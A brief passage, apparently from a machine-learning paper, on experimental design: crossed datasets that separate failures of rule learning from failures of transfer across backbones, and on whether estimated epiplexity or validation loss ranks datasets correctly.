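The crossed datasets would show whether the background itself matters. If B's relevance settings work only with B's background, a rich background interferes with learning the rule or with transferring it. Backbones that fail even in the ID→ID test would suggest a problem with learning, while failure only in the ID→OOD test would suggest a problem with transfer.

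The claim about proxies also depends on which dataset has the larger area under its loss curve. If backbone B leads on the common pool but dataset A has the larger area, the counterexample applies to both estimated epiplexity and validation loss. If backbone B leads and dataset B has the larger area, estimated epiplexity ranked the datasets correctly and only validation loss ranked them incorrectly.
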